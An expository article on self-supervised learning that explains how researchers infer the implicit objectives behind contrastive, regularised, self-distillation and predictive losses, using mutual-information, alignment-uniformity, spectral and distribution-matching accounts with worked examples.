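# What self-supervised models learn, and how their implicit objectives are inferred

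## What is an implicit objective, and how does it differ from the stated one?

Self-supervised learning (SSL) is a way of training neural networks on unlabelled data. In supervised learning, a person labels each example with the right answer, such as "dog" for a photograph of a dog. In SSL, the training procedure derives the answer from the example itself, so it can use any large collection of text or images. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (Balestriero, Ibrahim et al., 2023) credits SSL with deep learning's success in language, including large language models, and reports that in vision it has matched and sometimes beaten training with labels.

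A researcher can take a photograph of a dog chasing a ball along a beach, cut two random crops from it, alter the colours of each, and train a network to give both crops similar outputs. She can also blank out most of the photograph and train the network to fill in the gaps. With text, a network can learn to predict "ball" from "the dog chased the". Nobody tells the network what a dog is, but researchers hope that by learning to do such exercises well, it will pick up something about dogs and beaches that helps with other tasks later.

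Each exercise comes with a loss function, a formula that measures the network's error, and training adjusts the network's weights in small steps to reduce that error. This formula is the stated objective. It does not determine whether the network will encode the dog, the texture of the sand or the colour of the light. In *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) trained a network without labels and found that its features contained explicit information about which pixels belong to which object, although the loss has no term for objects. Researchers often say of such results that the network in effect optimised something other than the formula, and this unwritten quantity is the implicit objective. The phrase covers at least four different claims, and telling them apart requires some knowledge of the networks and the losses.

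### Encoder, head and probe

The encoder $f$ turns an input $x$ into a list of numbers $h = f(x)$, called the representation. A common image encoder produces 2,048 numbers per photograph. Many methods add a projection head $g$, a small extra network between the encoder and the loss, and use its output $z = g(h)$ in the loss. After training, people discard the head and keep the encoder.

So the stated objective applies to $z$, while researchers study and use $h$, and the two vectors can differ a lot. In *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020), Chen, Kornblith and colleagues added random quarter-turn rotations to the training images, then trained small classifiers to predict each image's rotation from $h$ or from $z$. Accuracy was 67.6% from $h$ but 25.6% from $z$, where guessing would give 25%. The loss had removed rotation information from $z$ while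 leaving much of it in $h$, one step earlier in the network.

Researchers usually use a linear probe to find out what $h$ contains. They freeze the encoder, train a linear classifier to predict a labeled property from $h$, and measure the classifier's accuracy on new inputs. High accuracy means that a weighted sum of the numbers in $h$ is enough to predict the property.

### The main families of stated objective

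Several families of self-supervised methods start from two altered versions, or views, of one input and train the network to represent them alike. If the loss measured only this agreement, the network could minimize it by outputting the same vector for every input, a failure called collapse. *Reverse Engineering Self-Supervised Learning* (Ben-Shaul, Galanti and colleagues, 2023) therefore describes such losses as having two components, one that draws the views of an input together and one that prevents collapse. The methods differ mostly in how they prevent collapse.

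Contrastive methods prevent collapse by pushing different inputs apart. SimCLR, the method of Chen and colleagues, draws two views from each of $N$ photographs. For a view $i$ and its partner $j$ the loss is

$$-\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

Here sim is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and the temperature $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss separates near vectors from far ones. The numerator grows as view $i$ and its partner become more similar. The denominator sums over all the other views in the batch and grows as view $i$ becomes more similar to any of them, so a constant output gives a high loss. Losses of this form are called InfoNCE.

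Regularised methods drop the comparison between photographs and constrain the statistics of the batch. The loss that Bardes, Ponce and LeCun (2021), in *VICReg*, introduced is

$$\lambda\, s(Z,Z') + \mu\,[v(Z)+v(Z')] + \nu\,[c(Z)+c(Z')]$$

where $Z$ and $Z'$ hold the vectors of the two sets of views. The term $s$ is the mean squared distance between partners. The term $v$ penalises any coordinate whose standard deviation across the batch falls below 1, which rules out a constant output. The term $c$ penalises covariance between coordinates, to stop a subtler collapse in which the coordinates vary but all carry the same information. Barlow Twins, an earlier method, works from a single matrix $C$, whose entry $C_{ij}$ is the correlation between coordinate $i$ in one view and coordinate $j$ in the other. *On the Optimal Representation Efficiency of Barlow Twins* (2025) gives its loss as $\sum_i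 (1-C_{ii})^2 + \lambda \sum_{i\neq j} C_{ij}^2$, which reaches zero when every coordinate agrees perfectly across views and correlates with no other.

Self-distillation methods have neither comparisons between inputs nor a statistical penalty. Their basic loss is

$$\| q(z) - \mathrm{sg}(z') \|^2$$

with both vectors rescaled to length 1. The predictor $q$ is one more small network, and sg, the stop-gradient, means that the training step treats $z'$ as a constant. In BYOL, the method of Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020), in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent*, $z'$ comes from a second network, the teacher, whose weights trail behind those of the first as a running average. SimSiam, from Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, uses the same network on both sides. DINO, the method behind the object outlines above, keeps the trailing teacher but turns both outputs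 into probability distributions, the teacher's after subtracting a running mean, and trains the first network to match the teacher's distribution.

The loss used by BYOL and SimSiam does not rule out collapse, in which every image receives the same output, so a low loss does not show that the encoder is useful. Chen and He demonstrated this by training SimSiam twice on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with identical settings except for the stop-gradient, which changes the training steps but not the value of the loss. Without the stop-gradient, the loss quickly fell to its minimum, the outputs collapsed, and a linear probe scored 0.1%, the rate of random guessing. With it, the loss stayed higher and the probe reached 67.7%.

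Pixel reconstruction avoids the problem because the images could not be reconstructed if the encoder gave them all the same representation. A masked autoencoder hides patches of the photograph $x$ and minimises $\| x - D(E(\tilde{x})) \|^2$, where $\tilde{x}$ is the masked photograph, $E$ is the encoder and $D$ is a decoder that reconstructs the whole photograph.

Latent prediction moves the guess from pixels to representations. In a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) the loss, as Dutta, Vyas and Roy (2026), in *From Alignment to Prediction*, write it, is in essence

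$$\| q(f(c)) - \mathrm{sg}(\bar{f}(t)) \|^2$$

where $c$ is the visible part of the input, $t$ the hidden part and $\bar{f}$ a second encoder, often a trailing copy as in BYOL. Other versions use one encoder throughout and add a penalty against collapse. The case for JEPA, as *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) puts it, is that pixel prediction makes a network spend capacity on texture and lighting, whereas a latent predictor can discard whatever it cannot predict.

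Language models are mostly trained to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. The loss is $-\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$, which is small when the network gives high probability to each token that came next.

These formulas look very different, but the image methods that compare views perform similarly. In a comparison by Bardes and colleagues, which used the same encoder design throughout, linear probes on ImageNet scored 69.3% for SimCLR, 71.3% for SimSiam, 73.2% for both VICReg and Barlow Twins, and 74.3% for BYOL. Training with labels gave 76.5%. The methods may therefore share an objective that does not appear in any of their formulas.

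### Four things people mean

The most tractable claim about an implicit objective is that minimising the loss is mathematically the same as optimising some other quantity, or a bound on it. That quantity can be called an equivalent objective. For example, an autoencoder compresses its input through a narrow layer and then reconstructs it, and its loss measures only reconstruction error. Zhao and Ting (2026) note in *Foundation Models for Astrophysics* that if the encoder and decoder are both linear, the best solution is the principal-component subspace, which consists of the few directions along which the data vary most. Training the network to reconstruct its input therefore in effect trains it to find those directions.

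Many implicit objectives have been proposed for modern losses. One formula can have several correct redescriptions, each exact only under its own conditions. *Self-supervised Learning from a Multi-view Perspective* (2020) interprets contrastive training as maximising the mutual information between the representation and the self-supervised signal, which is the amount that one reveals about the other. Shwartz-Ziv, Balestriero and colleagues (2023), in *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Variance-Invariance-Covariance Regularization*, also relate VICReg to mutual information, under stated assumptions. *Understanding Self-supervised Contrastive Learning through Supervised Objectives* (2025) derives a close relative of InfoNCE by approximating a loss that uses labels. Another well-known interpretation splits the contrastive loss into alignment and uniformity.

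A loss may also have many minima, in which case something other than the loss, called an inductive bias, determines where training ends. This bias can look like an objective. For example, the loss $(a+b-2)^2$ is zero for every pair of numbers that sums to 2. Gradient descent with small steps, starting from $a=b=0$, raises both numbers equally and stops at $a=b=1$, the solution with the smallest $a^2+b^2$. From that starting point, training keeps the numbers small even though the loss has no term that penalizes their size.

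BYOL and SimSiam pose a harder version of the same puzzle, because their stated losses are known to have a minimum that training doesn't reach, the collapsed solution in which every image gets the same output. Grill and colleagues hypothesised that BYOL's two networks don't jointly minimise any single loss, and that there is therefore no prior reason to expect them to collapse. Chen and He asked what SimSiam "implicitly optimized", and proposed that it alternates between optimising two sets of unknowns, the network's weights and a target vector for each image.

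Other writers use "implicit objective" to mean a feature criterion, a rule for which properties of the input the encoder keeps when it lacks room for all of them. Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026), in *Predictive Closure*, illustrate this with a video of a street junction and a JEPA that predicts the representation of the next observation. The traffic light changes at random, so keeping its colour increases the encoder's prediction error. But the current colour also helps to predict whether a waiting cyclist will ride off. The loss has no term for lights or cyclists. Levy and colleagues argue that, among the sets of features it has room for, the encoder will favour the set whose present values jointly carry the most information about that same set's next values, which can include the light's colour.

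All of these concern training. A run-time objective would be something the finished model optimises while it processes an input, with its weights fixed. For example, if a user gives a language model three English words, each followed by its French translation, and then a fourth English word, the model may well supply the fourth translation. The model is itself an optimiser if its internal computation amounts to fitting a rule to the three examples, but not if it only recognises a familiar kind of list.

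Inferring one of these claims from another is usually a mistake. For example, a trained linear autoencoder has an objective that is proved to be exactly equivalent, but when it runs it only multiplies its input by fixed matrices and does not optimise anything.

### Why success does not identify the objective

The same behaviour is compatible with many objectives. When Chen and colleagues trained SimCLR with only one kind of image alteration, the network could match views of the same photograph almost perfectly, but its representations were still poor. They conjectured that with cropping alone, the network was comparing colour histograms, because most patches of a photograph share a similar mix of colours. A network that compares histograms would do as well at this matching task as one that recognises dogs.

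Changing the data separates them. If colour is the shortcut, distorting the colours should block it. When Chen and colleagues raised the distortion from one-eighth strength to full strength, probe accuracy rose from 59.6% to 63.2%. The same change lowered the accuracy of a network trained with labels from 77.0% to 75.7%, so the gain probably did not come from a general benefit of more varied images. The result fits the conjecture well, but it does not show directly what the network had been computing.

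There are also competing explanations for why SimSiam does not collapse. Chen and He suggest that alternating optimisation is responsible, while *How Does SimSiam Avoid Collapse Without Negative Samples?* (2022) points to a component of the gradient that counteracts the outputs' drift towards a common centre. The absence of collapse in SimSiam favours neither explanation. Mirror SimSiam, a variant that does collapse, gives some support to the second, because the corresponding component of its gradient has the opposite sign.

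Earlier accounts of JEPA judged each feature by how predictable it is on its own. Levy and colleagues show that their rule and the earlier ones coincide whenever features evolve independently, so no amount of such data could distinguish them. They therefore built image sequences in which an unpredictable feature helps to predict others, just as a traffic light helps to predict the movement of cars, and strengthened the link step by step. The feature became easier to decode as it became more useful for prediction, which the earlier accounts give no reason to expect. This is good evidence for the rule, but weaker evidence about natural video, because the sequences were simple by design and the representations were deliberately too small to hold everything.

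Claims about a network's implicit objective rest on three kinds of evidence. Theory derives what a network must end up computing from its loss and training rule, but it is only as reliable as its assumptions, which often include linear networks or a perfectly trained predictor. Measurement examines the representations of trained networks. For example, *Do Self-Supervised and Supervised Methods Learn Similar Visual Representations?* (Grigg, Busbridge and colleagues, 2021) compared a contrastive network with a supervised one and found that the contrastive objective implicitly fits the supervised objective in the intermediate layers. Behavioural tests use only inputs and outputs, so they work on models whose weights are secret, but they leave the most alternative explanations possible.

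## What does minimising the loss amount to?

Theorists have proposed several equivalent objectives for joint-embedding losses. They are easier to compare on an invented dataset of four pictures: a dog on a beach, a dog on grass, a cat on a beach and a cat on grass. Cropping can make two of these pictures hard to tell apart. A tight crop of the dog on the beach removes most of the sand, so it could also have come from the dog on grass, and a crop that is nearly all sand could have come from the cat on the beach.

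Suppose the two views in a positive pair look like the same animal on the same background with probability 0.75, the same animal on different backgrounds with probability 0.2, and different animals on the same background with probability 0.05. The views never differ in both animal and background. An encoder trained on these pairs could keep the animal, the background, both, or a scrambled mixture of the two.

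### Mutual information

The oldest of these proposals is that the loss maximises mutual information, for which the formula is

$$I(X;Y) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}\right]$$

Mutual information is zero when the two variables are independent. In the four-picture dataset, one view carries about 1.01 bits of information about its partner. An encoder that kept only the animal would preserve 0.71 bits of this, and one that kept only the background would preserve 0.28. So if the encoder can keep only one yes-or-no feature, it maximises mutual information by keeping the animal.

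Some early methods were designed around mutual information. Hjelm, Fedorov and colleagues (2018), in *Learning deep representations by mutual information estimation and maximization*, trained an encoder to maximise an estimate of the mutual information between its input and its output. They also found that building knowledge about locality in the input into the objective made the representations much more useful, an early hint that mutual information alone did not explain their usefulness.

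InfoNCE has a precise connection to mutual information, whether the network compares views by SimCLR's cosine or by some other score $s(x,y)$. If the network must pick each view's partner from $K$ candidates, its loss $\mathcal{L}$ satisfies

$$I(X;Y) \ge \log K - \mathcal{L}$$

Lowering the loss therefore raises a guaranteed minimum for the mutual information. This minimum can never exceed $\log K$, which is about 4.85 for a batch of 128, however much information the views share. The guarantee requires the wrong candidates to be independent random draws. Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues proved in *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* (2019) that without independence the quantity is in general neither a lower nor an upper bound on the mutual information. Practitioners often ignore this condition. In one speech system, for example, wrong candidates from the same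 speaker worked better than candidates from a mixture of speakers, which the theory calls for.

A more basic objection is that mutual information does not change under any invertible transformation of the representation. Suppose an encoder places the four pictures at the corners of a square, with the dogs at two opposite corners and the cats at the other two. Each picture still has its own corner, so the representation keeps all 1.01 bits. But no straight line separates the dogs from the cats, so a linear probe can classify at most three of the four correctly. Tschannen and colleagues point out that lossless compression, such as PNG, also preserves all the information in an image, and that a linear classifier would probably do worse on the compressed file than on the pixels.

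They tested how much this matters on MNIST's handwritten digits. They cut each image in half, treated the top and bottom as two views, and trained encoders to maximise either InfoNCE or a second estimate of mutual information. They then trained a linear probe to predict the digit from the representation of the top half. For comparison, a linear classifier on the raw pixels of the top half scores about 85%, and networks trained with labels score about 94%.

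One experiment used encoders that are invertible by construction, so their true mutual information was already at its maximum before training and could not change. The estimated mutual information still rose during training, and the accuracy of a linear probe rose with it, so training was improving something other than mutual information. Another encoder of the same kind was trained to make the probe's task as hard as possible. The probe was then less accurate on the encoder's output than on raw pixels, although the encoder's mutual information was still maximal.

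In another experiment, the encoders could discard information. The researchers added the same random noise to both halves of each image, so an encoder that maximised mutual information would have had to preserve the noise. The encoders started close to the identity function, which preserves all information. As probe accuracy rose, they became steadily harder to invert, which suggests that they were suppressing the noise.

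Tighter bounds did not help either. When a small neural network computed the score $s$, the second estimator came closer to the true mutual information, but the representations were barely better than raw pixels. The simplest score, a weighted product of the two vectors, gave the loosest bound and the best representations. Architecture also mattered. Convolutional and fully connected encoders trained to the same value of the bound produced representations of clearly different quality, although both reached about 94% accuracy when trained with labels.

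These were small networks working on half-digits, and a linear probe was the only test of quality. But the invertible encoders still refute the claim that maximal mutual information makes a representation useful, because one counterexample is enough. The inequality holds under its conditions, but it does not explain why contrastive representations are good. Tschannen and colleagues suggest an explanation based on metric learning, a field that trains networks to place related items closer together than unrelated ones. When the score is an inner product, InfoNCE has the same form as a loss from that field.

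### Alignment and uniformity

Distance is also central to the account that Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, proposed. In what follows, $f(x)$ stands for the vector that enters the loss, including any projection head. Wang and Isola consider losses that rescale this vector to length 1, so that every input becomes a point on a sphere. They define two quantities:

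$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\ \text{positive}}\, \|f(x)-f(y)\|^{\alpha}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{uniform}} = \log \mathbb{E}_{x,y\ \text{independent}}\, e^{-t\|f(x)-f(y)\|^2}$$

Alignment is good when partners lie close together, and uniformity is good when the points as a whole spread evenly over the sphere. The second formula uses an exponential because a simpler measure, such as the average inner product between points, would be the same for an even spread as for half the points at the north pole and half at the south pole.

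Wang and Isola proved that as the number $M$ of wrong candidates grows, the contrastive loss minus $\log M$ approaches

$$-\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{positive}}\left[f(x)^{\top} f(y)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\log \mathbb{E}_{x^-} e^{f(x^-)^{\top} f(x)/\tau}\right]$$

where $x^-$ is an independent draw from the data. The first term reaches its minimum exactly when partners coincide. The second reaches its minimum when the points are perfectly uniform, if the data allow that. The difference between the actual loss and this limit shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{M}$.

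The objection about invertible maps does not apply to this account. Up to a constant, the second term is the negative of an estimate of the representation's entropy, which measures how spread out the representation is. High entropy also contributes to high mutual information, because $I(f(x);f(y)) = H(f(x)) - H(f(x)\mid f(y))$. But high mutual information otherwise requires only that one view's vector be predictable from the other's, while alignment requires the two vectors to be close together.

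Two arrangements of the pictures at the corners of the square have the same mutual information and uniformity but different mean squared distances between partners. On a circle of radius 1, that distance is 0.9 when the two dogs are at opposite corners. It is 0.5 when the dogs are side by side and pictures that share a background are also side by side, and a linear probe can then recover both the animal and the background.

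The two terms also conflict. Positive pairs connect all four pictures in a chain, so a perfectly aligned encoder would have to give every picture the same vector. How much of the background the encoder retains depends on the terms' weights. An encoder that places both dogs at one point and both cats at the opposite point discards the background. With $\alpha=t=2$ and equal weights, its combined loss is higher than that of the better square (−0.49 against −0.85), but it is lower if alignment counts three times as much (−0.09 against 0.15).

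To test whether alignment and uniformity matter in practice, Wang and Isola trained 306 encoders on STL-10, a set of small photographs, using different mixtures of the contrastive loss and their own two terms. The encoders with both good alignment and good uniformity did best on classification. The best encoder trained on the two terms alone reached 81.15% accuracy, compared with 80.46% for the best trained on the contrastive loss alone. The figures were 74.6% and 72.8% on 100 classes of ImageNet, and nearly equal on the full dataset.

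A correlation like this could have a common cause, so they also intervened by taking an encoder trained at a poor temperature and continuing its training on one or both terms. Improving alignment alone or uniformity alone worsened the other and lowered classification accuracy, while improving both raised accuracy steadily. This is fairly strong evidence that the two properties affect how useful the representation is.

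The evidence from text is less favourable. Encoders trained to match neighbouring sentences from books did better with the contrastive loss alone than with the two terms, scoring 77.5% against 73.8% at judging whether film reviews were positive, and 83.9% against 81.0% on product reviews. The theorem does not strictly apply to this method, which uses two different encoders and rescales their outputs only at evaluation. Still, the contrastive loss evidently contributed something that the two terms did not.

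### The augmentation graph

For a close relative of the contrastive loss, it is possible to calculate exactly how the conflict between the two terms works out. HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*, start from a graph whose points are all the views that augmentation could ever produce, from every image that could occur. An edge joins two views if they can come from the same image. Two photographs of very different French bulldogs share no views directly, but a long chain of intermediate bulldogs can connect them, whereas connections from dogs to cats are rare. The loss is

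$$\mathcal{L}(f) = -2\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{positive}}\left[f(x)^{\top} f(x^+)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{independent}}\left[\left(f(x)^{\top} f(x^-)\right)^2\right]$$

Let $w_{xx'}$ be the probability that a positive pair consists of the views $x$ and $x'$, and let $w_x$ be the overall probability of view $x$. Put the values $w_{xx'}/\sqrt{w_x w_{x'}}$ in a matrix $A$, and stack the vectors $\sqrt{w_x}\,f(x)$ as the rows of a matrix $F$. Multiplying out the squares gives

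$$\|A - FF^{\top}\|^2 = \mathcal{L}(f) + \text{constant}$$

So minimising the loss means approximating $A$ as well as possible with $k$-dimensional vectors. The best approximation uses the $k$ eigenvectors of $A$ with the largest eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a pattern of values over the views that $A$ only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. Spectral clustering, a much older technique for dividing a graph into groups, uses the same eigenvectors.

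For the four pictures, in the order dog-beach, dog-grass, cat-beach, cat-grass, the matrix is

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.75 & 0.2 & 0.05 & 0\\ 0.2 & 0.75 & 0 & 0.05\\ 0.05 & 0 & 0.75 & 0.2\\ 0 & 0.05 & 0.2 & 0.75\end{pmatrix}$$

Each pattern's eigenvalue is the probability that partners have the same value minus the probability that they have opposite values. The pattern that is 1 everywhere has eigenvalue 1. The class pattern, +1 for dogs and −1 for cats, has eigenvalue 0.75 + 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.9. The background pattern, +1 for beach and −1 for grass, has eigenvalue 0.75 − 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.6. The interaction pattern, +1 for the dog on the beach and the cat on grass and −1 for the other two, has eigenvalue 0.75 − 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.5.

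A two-dimensional encoder therefore keeps the constant pattern and the class. It maps both dogs to about (1, 0.95) and both cats to about (1, −0.95), so a probe for class scores 100%, while a probe for background performs at chance. Its loss is −1.81, whereas keeping the background instead of the class would give at best −1.36. If the two confusion probabilities are swapped, the class pattern has eigenvalue 0.6 and the background pattern has 0.9, so minimising the same loss produces an encoder that keeps the background and discards the class. A three-dimensional encoder would keep both.

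HaoChen and colleagues proved that a linear probe will have a small error if the graph has few edges between classes and the representation has more dimensions than the graph has separate clusters. Their proof doesn't need the assumption, made in earlier proofs, that two views of an image are independent once the class is known. That assumption is clearly false for two crops of the same photograph.

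The eigenvectors determine the representation only up to an invertible linear transformation, which makes no difference to a linear probe. Many other losses also leave the representation undetermined, but allow a smaller set of transformations. *On the Asymptotics of Self-Supervised Pre-training* (Tinati and Tu, 2026) notes that losses such as SimCLR's depend only on similarities between vectors, which stay the same when all the vectors are rotated together. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect a single coordinate of a representation to mean anything by itself.

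Similar results hold for other losses. Fleissner, Ghoshdastidar and Kpotufe (2026), in *An Analysis of Self-Supervised Pre-Training with Dependent Samples*, survey work showing that the best representation for kernel methods, deep linear networks and very wide networks is a projection onto particular eigenvectors. In some of these simplified models, training learns the directions one at a time. Roughly speaking, self-supervised losses keep the directions that change least between an input and its augmented version, whereas principal components follow the largest variation in the data. Fleissner and colleagues tested this on images of three digits, using a small network with random weights and adding noise to the border pixels. Projecting onto the few directions that the noise changed least was enough to reach the best available classification accuracy. They warn that adding too many augmentations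 can also remove useful features, as would happen if the augmentations together masked every pixel. Their analysis does not cover next-token prediction.

Saunshi and colleagues (2022) objected that the spectral account's optimum is degenerate unless the analysis also includes the network's inductive bias. For example, if both confusion probabilities are zero, no view can be mistaken for another picture, so $A$ has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and all four eigenvalues are 1. A two-dimensional encoder can then reach the lowest possible loss, −2, by keeping the class, the background, the interaction or any mixture of them.

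Real photographs may be close to this situation, because crops of two different dogs almost never match pixel for pixel. HaoChen and colleagues assume that the chains of intermediate images exist in the full population but accept that a training set may not contain them. The network must therefore treat similar images alike without training on the images that connect them. A network flexible enough to assign any vector to any training image could minimise the loss without learning anything about animals. In the MNIST experiment, convolutional and fully connected encoders reached the same loss value with different representations, which supports this objection.

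The spectral account is the most informative of the three about which features the model retains, but only when views of different images overlap substantially. Otherwise, the preference for some features over others must come from the architecture or from training.

### Matching a chosen distribution

Mikulasch and Zenke (2026), in *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning via Latent Distribution Matching*, aim to derive most joint-embedding losses from a single principle. The encoder turns each positive pair into two vectors $z$ and $z'$, and these vectors follow some distribution $R(z,z')$ over the whole dataset. The researcher also chooses a model $P_\theta(z,z')$ of how such pairs ought to be distributed. Training then makes $R$ match $P_\theta$, by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch that is zero only when two distributions are equal. Writing out its definition,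 with the sign reversed so that higher is better, gives

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{LDM}} = -D_{KL}[R \,\|\, P_\theta] = \mathbb{E}_R\left[\log P_\theta(z,z')\right] + H_R[z,z']$$

The first term is high when the pairs are probable under the model, and corresponds to alignment. The second is the entropy of the pairs and corresponds to uniformity. If the encoder is invertible on the data, maximising $\mathcal{F}_{\text{LDM}}$ is equivalent to fitting a probabilistic model to the data by maximum likelihood.

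Adding the mutual information between $z$ and $z'$ gives a variant, $\mathcal{F}_{\text{MI}}$. When both views have the same overall distribution, the joint entropy is $2H_R[z]$ minus the mutual information, so the sum simplifies to

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{MI}} = \mathbb{E}_R\left[\log P_\theta(z,z')\right] + 2H_R[z]$$

Familiar losses follow from choosing a model and a way to estimate the entropy. For VICReg, assume that $z$ could lie anywhere with equal probability and that $z'$ follows a Gaussian distribution centred on $z$ with variance $\sigma^2$. The log-probability of a pair is then $-\|z-z'\|^2/2\sigma^2$ plus a constant. Now estimate the entropy as if the representations were Gaussian too, with covariance matrix $\Sigma$. This gives

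$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{MI}} = -\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x)-f(x')\|^2 + \log|\Sigma|$$

When the covariances are small, the last term is approximately

$$\log|\Sigma| \approx \sum_i \log \Sigma_{ii} - \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i\ne j}\frac{\Sigma_{ij}^2}{\Sigma_{ii}\Sigma_{jj}}$$

The log-determinant of the covariance matrix increases with the variance of each coordinate and decreases with the covariance between coordinates, and VICReg's two penalties control these same quantities. The match is approximate because VICReg's variance penalty is zero once the standard deviation reaches 1, while the log-determinant keeps rising with variance.

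For SimCLR, put the vectors on a sphere, assume that $z$ is uniform there, and let the probability of $z'$ be proportional to $\exp(\beta z^{\top}z')$, so that partners tend to be close. Estimate the entropy by placing a small bump of probability around every other point and adding the bumps up. The result is

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{MI}} = \beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[f(x)^{\top}f(x')\right] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[\log \mathbb{E}_{x^-} e^{\beta f(x)^{\top}f(x^-)}\right]$$

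With $\beta = 1/\tau$, these are the two terms of Wang and Isola's limit with the sign reversed, except that the second has twice the weight. The factor of two disappears if the model uses the encoder's overall distribution instead of assuming a uniform one.

The framework also addresses BYOL and SimSiam, whose losses do not rule out collapse. In a method with a stop-gradient, the training step is the same as if the objective were

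$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log P_\theta(z'\mid z)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\log P_{\mathrm{sg}(\theta)}(z'\mid \mathrm{sg}(z))\right]$$

The subtracted part holds the predictor and its input constant. If the predictor is accurate, this part estimates the entropy of $z'$ given $z$, so each step pushes the representations to spread out even though the written loss has no term for this. The argument requires the predictor to learn faster than the encoder, so it isn't reliable for training runs in which the predictor falls behind.

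To test whether mutual information matters, Mikulasch and Zenke trained the same image encoder with and without the added mutual information for each of six combinations of space and entropy estimator. The table gives linear-probe accuracy in percent on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in 100 classes, and on 100 classes of ImageNet.

| Space and entropy estimator | CIFAR-100, without | CIFAR-100, with | ImageNet-100, without | ImageNet-100, with |
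|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plane, bumps | 65.3 | 65.3 | 72.6 | 72.7 |
| Plane, nearest neighbours | 65.6 | 65.8 | 74.3 | 73.7 |
| Plane, covariance (VICReg when "with") | 69.5 | 68.6 | 75.9 | 74.7 |
| Sphere, bumps (SimCLR when "with") | 64.8 | 66.0 | 72.1 | 73.1 |
| Sphere, nearest neighbours | 64.3 | 64.5 | 72.6 | 73.3 |
| Sphere, covariance | 65.4 | 65.4 | 73.0 | 72.3 |

Adding mutual information never changes accuracy by more than about 1.2 points, and the direction varies. Choosing a different space or estimator changes accuracy by up to 5 points on CIFAR-100. In the VICReg and SimCLR rows, the effect of adding mutual information on CIFAR-100 is larger than the variation between repeated runs, so it is probably real. But it helps SimCLR and hurts VICReg. These results fit what Tschannen and colleagues found with much smaller networks.

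Mikulasch and Zenke argue that the effect is small because maximising entropy encourages the encoder to give different inputs different representations. An encoder that does so already preserves all the mutual information, so the extra term has nothing to add. One of their experiments supports this explanation, because the extra term did matter for an encoder that couldn't be invertible. They trained this encoder to assign each handwritten digit probabilities over ten categories, using two different images of the same digit as a positive pair. The categories matched the digits with 99% accuracy without the extra term, but collapsed with it unless the researchers deliberately gave the model a wrong estimate of how often partners belong together.

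They also suggest that self-supervised encoders may discard very little and mainly rearrange the data so that useful properties are easy to read. Representations often have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, while natural images are estimated to vary along only a few tens, so a representation has room to keep nearly all of that variation. A strong version of this claim is hard to reconcile with SimCLR, whose loss removed almost all information about rotation when rotation was one of the augmentations. The claim may hold better for properties that the augmentations don't change.

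### Recovering the variables behind the data

If an encoder does preserve nearly everything, the remaining question is how it arranges what it keeps. Identifiability theorems give conditions under which every optimal encoder arrives at essentially the same arrangement. The one that Mikulasch and Zenke prove concerns sequences such as video. It supposes that some true variables $\tilde z_t$, for example the position of a moving object, generate each observation, and it makes the following assumptions:

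- Given the past, $\tilde z_t$ follows a Gaussian distribution. Its mean can be any smooth function of the past, but the noise must affect every direction, and its covariance must not depend on the state. The researcher's model has the same form.
- Different values of the true variables always produce different observations, the encoder can tell these observations apart, and training matches the two distributions perfectly.
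- The predictions cover the whole space of variables, so that changing the past can move the predicted mean in any direction.

Then the learned representation is $A\tilde z_t + c$ for some invertible matrix $A$ and constant vector $c$. The encoder has recovered the true variables, apart from rotation, stretching and shifting.

The proof looks at the function $h$ that takes the true variables to the learned ones. Because both distributions are Gaussian and $h$ links them, the log-probabilities must satisfy

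$$\|h(\tilde z_t) - \hat p\|^2 - 2\log|J_h(\tilde z_t)| = \|\tilde z_t - p\|^2 + \text{constant}$$

Here $p$ and $\hat p$ are the true and learned predictions from the past, $J_h$ is the matrix of derivatives of $h$, $|J_h|$ is the absolute value of its determinant, and the inverse noise covariances weight the squared lengths. Differentiating both sides with respect to the present and then the past removes every term that involves only one of them, and the remaining equation implies that $J_h$ is constant. So $h$ is affine, meaning a linear map plus a constant shift. Intuitively, the noise has the same size at every point, and an encoder that stretched one region more than another would make that size vary.

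Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) proved a similar result earlier for contrastive learning on pairs of inputs. According to Mikulasch and Zenke, that approach requires averages over the true variables, which are available only in special cases such as a uniform distribution on a sphere. The newer theorem holds for any overall distribution of the variables and applies to any method that matches the distributions while keeping the encoder invertible.

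In a simulation that met the Gaussian assumption, Mikulasch and Zenke rendered a dot with nonlinear motion as a series of images, distorted them with a swirl, and trained a two-dimensional encoder on them. A linear readout of the representation explained 94% of the variation in the dot's true position. Models with a stop-gradient did worse and retained some nonlinear distortion, probably because their estimate of entropy is only a heuristic. In a separate test, recovery worsened when there were more than four true variables.

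Some of the variables behind real photographs and video clearly violate these assumptions, and nobody knows whether the rest satisfy them. Whether an animal is a dog or a cat, for example, is not a continuous quantity with Gaussian noise, so the theorem does not apply to the four pictures. Researchers can still check one of the theorem's predictions without knowing the true variables. If two networks both met the conditions on the same data, their representations would differ only by a linear map and a shift. A failure to find such a map between separately trained models would therefore show that at least one of them does not meet the conditions.

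## In what order are features learned, and which solution does training reach?

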